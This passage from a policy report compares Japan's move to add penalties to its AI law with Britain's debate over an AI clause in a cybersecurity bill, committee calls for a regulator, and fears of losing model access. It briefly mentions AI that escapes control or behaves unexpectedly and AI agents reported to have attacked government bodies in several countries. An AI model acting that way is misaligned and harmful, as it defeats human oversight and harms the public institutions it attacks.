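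By then the government had doubts about the Act. It revised the Basic Plan after only about six months because AI was advancing so fast. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, officials had in mind models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the cyberattacks they might enable. In the new plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, the government promised to keep the Act itself under constant review.

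That review began on 28 October, when a working group on AI legislation met for the first time. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the group that the debate could no longer be just about tightening or loosening regulation. Members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases and failed in others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One member pointed out that Article 16 is written for cases where harm has already happened, and asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely.

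The working group then reported that some companies had not cooperated with a government inquiry under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞 on 19 November. The group did not identify the companies or the inquiry, so the companies may not have been foreign. Either way, their failure to cooperate weakens the study group's claim that a duty without a penalty would be effective enough.

### Penalties for the most capable AI

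The working group's plan resembles the idea that the LDP shelved in 2024. Three of the five people who wrote that draft, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the professor Naoto Ikegai, are among the group's seven members.

The group divided AI by capability and by type of risk. It saw a strong need for new binding law only where highly capable AI poses certain serious risks, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. These risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and serious disruption caused by AI behaving unexpectedly. The last is similar to the risk for which the study group had found no existing law.

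Under the group's outline of 18 November, companies offering such AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. 日本時事新聞 explains that the penalties would be "indirect". If the Californian company failed to secure its model, it would risk punishment only if it ignored what officials then required of it. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine a developer for breaching the duty itself.

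On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel set out a draft bill to add penalties to Japan's AI law, and the government wants to submit it to the Diet soon, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). One aim is to deal with AI that escapes control, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which cites the Kyodo news agency. Companies that disobey orders could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could be imprisoned for up to a year, according to Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026). The fine is small for a large developer. California's law on frontier models allows penalties of up to $1 million, and the EU's maximum rises with turnover.

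Developers disagreed about how much the law should require. At a hearing on 11 November, Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including risk reports every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations, and it wanted Japan to count reports made under the Hiroshima process towards any legal duty. Google opposed pre-release duties and wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if the rules did not reach foreign ones.

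The working group cited the EU's and California's laws when explaining why Japan should act, and it wanted Japan's rules to fit with those abroad. But it rejected a general law covering all of AI's risks and called regulating the development and use of AI as such "not appropriate". It saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI.

That policy is still active. A government council is discussing how to relax rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and plans to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government also intends to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make AI easier to use.

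The working group's outline did not specify how capable a model must be for the new duties to apply. It would cover foreign services with a certain number of users in Japan, but members had already asked how the government would enforce the rules abroad. Officials can approach OpenAI or Anthropic through their Japanese companies, but they would find it harder to collect a fine from a developer with no office or assets in Japan. Members also raised the case of openly released models whose developer nobody can identify.

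## Britain since summer 2026: fear of losing access to models, and pressure for a law

At the end of 2025, British ministers defended the lack of an AI law by saying that existing laws covered the technology. The government nonetheless sought some legal power over AI developers in 2026, through a clause in a cybersecurity bill. By the end of that year, ministers were also arguing that a law on frontier AI could cause Britain to lose access to the best models.

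Pressure for a law grew in the early autumn of 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) links this partly to reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. American companies had built the agents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had also resigned because he believed AI companies were failing to "act responsibly".

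### An AI clause in a cybersecurity bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which make organisations that run essential services secure their computer systems and report serious disruption. The bill was not about AI at that point. The government's *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026, lists the sectors covered: energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure, online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own field.

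The bill would add data centres, larger IT contractors and any supplier that a regulator designates as critical. The government had in mind cases like the June 2024 cyberattack on a company that supplied pathology services to the National Health Service (NHS). The attack forced the NHS to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and contributed to a patient's death.

The 2018 regulations were Britain's version of an EU directive. The EU has since replaced that directive with a stricter one, NIS2, which Britain does not have to follow. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* finds similarities between the bill and NIS2 but describes the bill as narrower and less prescriptive for companies. Britain was therefore adapting an old EU framework to deal with AI, even though it had declined to copy the EU's AI law.

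Some peers wanted the bill to deal with AI from the start. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services it covers, in order to find out whether it already included large language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Peers also asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) calls an AI "kill switch". In September the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, rejected amendments that would have extended the bill to AI developers.

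The government was already less settled than this suggested. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products. In the written statement, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. It was looking at ways to:

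- identify and report near misses;
- reduce AI-driven risk across organisations;
- investigate AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own AI clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them happening again. Smith (2026) reads it far more broadly in a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers run their own tests, and would let ministers impose sanctions on companies that refused.

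Smith expects the clause to apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company uses an AI model, a regulator could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if the developer only published the model for others to download and build on. This would give regulators some of the power over developers that the Conservatives had found lacking in 2024, but only for essential services and the digital services in the bill, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool.

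Smith also objected that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little more than one day, 26 October, to examine it. The objection has some merit because the clause's effect depends heavily on rules that ministers have yet to write. The government plans to consult industry and then set the details through secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act and Parliament examines less closely than a bill. According to the June summary, the bill's provisions on critical suppliers and incident reporting also need secondary legislation before they take effect. So does a separate power for the government to order companies to act against an imminent threat to national security.

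The bill does not seem to have become law by early December. A major vote was due on 24 November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The magazine Business Quarter still called it a bill on 2 December. The Commons must also agree to any changes made in the Lords.

### What the Californian company owes in Britain

For now, the Californian company from the first section has no duties in Britain specific to frontier models. It can release its model without notifying the government, showing anyone its safety tests or publishing a summary of its training data. AISI may ask to test the model first, but the company can refuse. If the model later behaves dangerously, no AI law requires the company to report it. The company must still obey Britain's ordinary laws, above all data protection law if it handles the personal data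 of people in the UK.

Narayan has suggested that copyright law already does much of what an AI law would do. At Labour's autumn conference he said that copyright law made developing a frontier language model in Britain illegal, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this overstated the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid training a model.

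Copyright law is an even weaker constraint on a company that trains its models abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The Californian company trained its model in the US, so it would probably have the same defence.

Even if the cyber bill passes with its AI clause, the company would face new duties only after ministers had made the detailed rules, and perhaps only if essential services such as hospitals or power companies relied on its model.

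### Two committees ask for much more

Two parliamentary committees concluded that Britain needed more than a clause in a cyber bill. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is made up of MPs and peers and reported on 14 September. It was mainly concerned with harm to people already affected by AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), cites AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, or scans faces in public without consent.

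The committee called the law on such uses "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no regulator coordinates the others, so some victims cannot get redress. It also argued that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find a fault or prevent the harm. It wanted whoever could best prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

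The committee proposed a comprehensive AI law, broadly similar to the AI Act, with duties proportionate to the risk of each system. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This was essentially the position of the 2023 white paper, and it is a weak answer to the point about liability, because specialist regulators often lack authority over a model's developer.

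The second committee was the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne. It looked at frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British law and policy:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk;
2. no legal power for the state to examine models;
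3. no independent check on developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release;
5. no duty to provide evidence of safety before release;
6. no duty to report incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

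The AI Act already closes several of these gaps for the most capable models, including those on incident reporting and the power to restrict a model. The eighth gap matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more such models, and that they are hard to control once released.

The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release it under present law. The committee therefore proposed a regulator able to halt models. It also recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

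Byrne's committee rejected the view that regulation had to come at the expense of growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, but argued that people and businesses would not adopt AI they did not trust, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. It therefore based its case for new rules on the same possible gains that ministers had cited as a reason to avoid them.

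### An international agreement first

Ministers did not dispute that frontier AI was dangerous. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. But Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that year, wanted other countries to agree on safeguards before Britain passed its own AI law.

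On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. G20 leaders would agree it at their summit that November. According to Business Quarter, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and the use of AI for beneficial purposes. Burnham had already discussed the plan with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and intended to talk to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

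The compact overlaps with the committee's list, particularly on incident reporting and independent evaluation. The government therefore agrees with much of what its critics want developers to do, but disagrees about whether Britain should act alone in requiring it. The advantage of common rules is that a developer could not escape them by avoiding Britain.

One weakness of the plan is its timing. The summit is more than three years after Labour first promised a frontier bill, and the government has set no date for a law to follow it. Burnham acknowledged that AI might advance so fast that governments would have to introduce safeguards before the summit. The other weakness, which he also accepted, is that the cyber bill does not fully address the problem.

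The other is enforcement. If the compact leaves this to each government, as the G7's Hiroshima code does, Britain will still need a domestic law to bind a developer that ignores it. The G20 also includes the United States and China, and ministers cite their rivalry in AI as one reason for not acting alone.

### Would a law cost Britain access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the most direct case against a law in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He called it counterproductive and said no country could pass such a law on its own. He worried that Britain might take "a legal step" and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that having rules but nobody to regulate was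 as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

Losing access to models would be serious for Britain because it has no leading developer of general-purpose models and its government now relies on frontier AI for cybersecurity. In two pilot programmes, the government used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, according to Narayan's October statement.

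Reynolds's argument, however, concerns both the ability of British people and companies to use a model once it is on sale and AISI's ability to examine a model before release. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is a good answer on sales, but it does not settle whether developers would keep showing AISI their unreleased models.

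*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compares when 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 became available in the United States, the EU and the UK. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 40) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases it examined mainly to regulation. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

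Smith cites these percentages as evidence that regulation is already slowing British access. The study does support the claim that regulation can delay models, but its other findings make the danger look smaller:

- The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on an index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use the model from the start.
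- Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market.
- Meta was responsible for a disproportionate share. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Britain has had such a law throughout, and ministers do not propose to abolish it to get models sooner. The EU had more delays than Britain despite having a similar law. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. In that case, a British frontier law might cause little delay if its requirements were clear, but could cause considerable delay if they were vague.

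GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or stopped any release. This is encouraging for supporters of a British law, but the study could not test the Act properly because the rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. There seems to have been no clear case of a developer withholding a model from the EU because of the Act since enforcement began in August 2026, but four months is too short to be confident.

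The EU's rules also weaken Reynolds's claim that a country cannot act alone. A developer that sells in the EU already has to test its most capable models and report serious incidents. If a British law accepted the same evidence, complying would add little work. A developer would have more reason to stay away if Britain demanded something different, because the British market is much smaller than the EU's. The fear of losing access to models is therefore a better reason to avoid an unusually demanding law than to avoid any law.

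The officials' fear about AISI is harder to test, because GovAI studied releases, not the private arrangements that precede them. AISI would lose valuable access if developers stopped cooperating. It recently found, for example, that two OpenAI systems could beat its hardest hacking test. Developers might worry that whatever AISI learned would reach the new regulator, even if the two were separate. But a legal right to examine models would protect AISI if a developer changed its mind about cooperating.

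The voluntary arrangement is not secure either. Narayan told Parliament that Britain had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The talks succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October. But the need for them suggests that Britain could lose this access even without passing a law.

American policy can also cut off access to models already on sale. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, Fable, which was widely available, and Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Avoiding AI regulation may please Washington, but it does not guarantee that Britain will keep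 access to the models.
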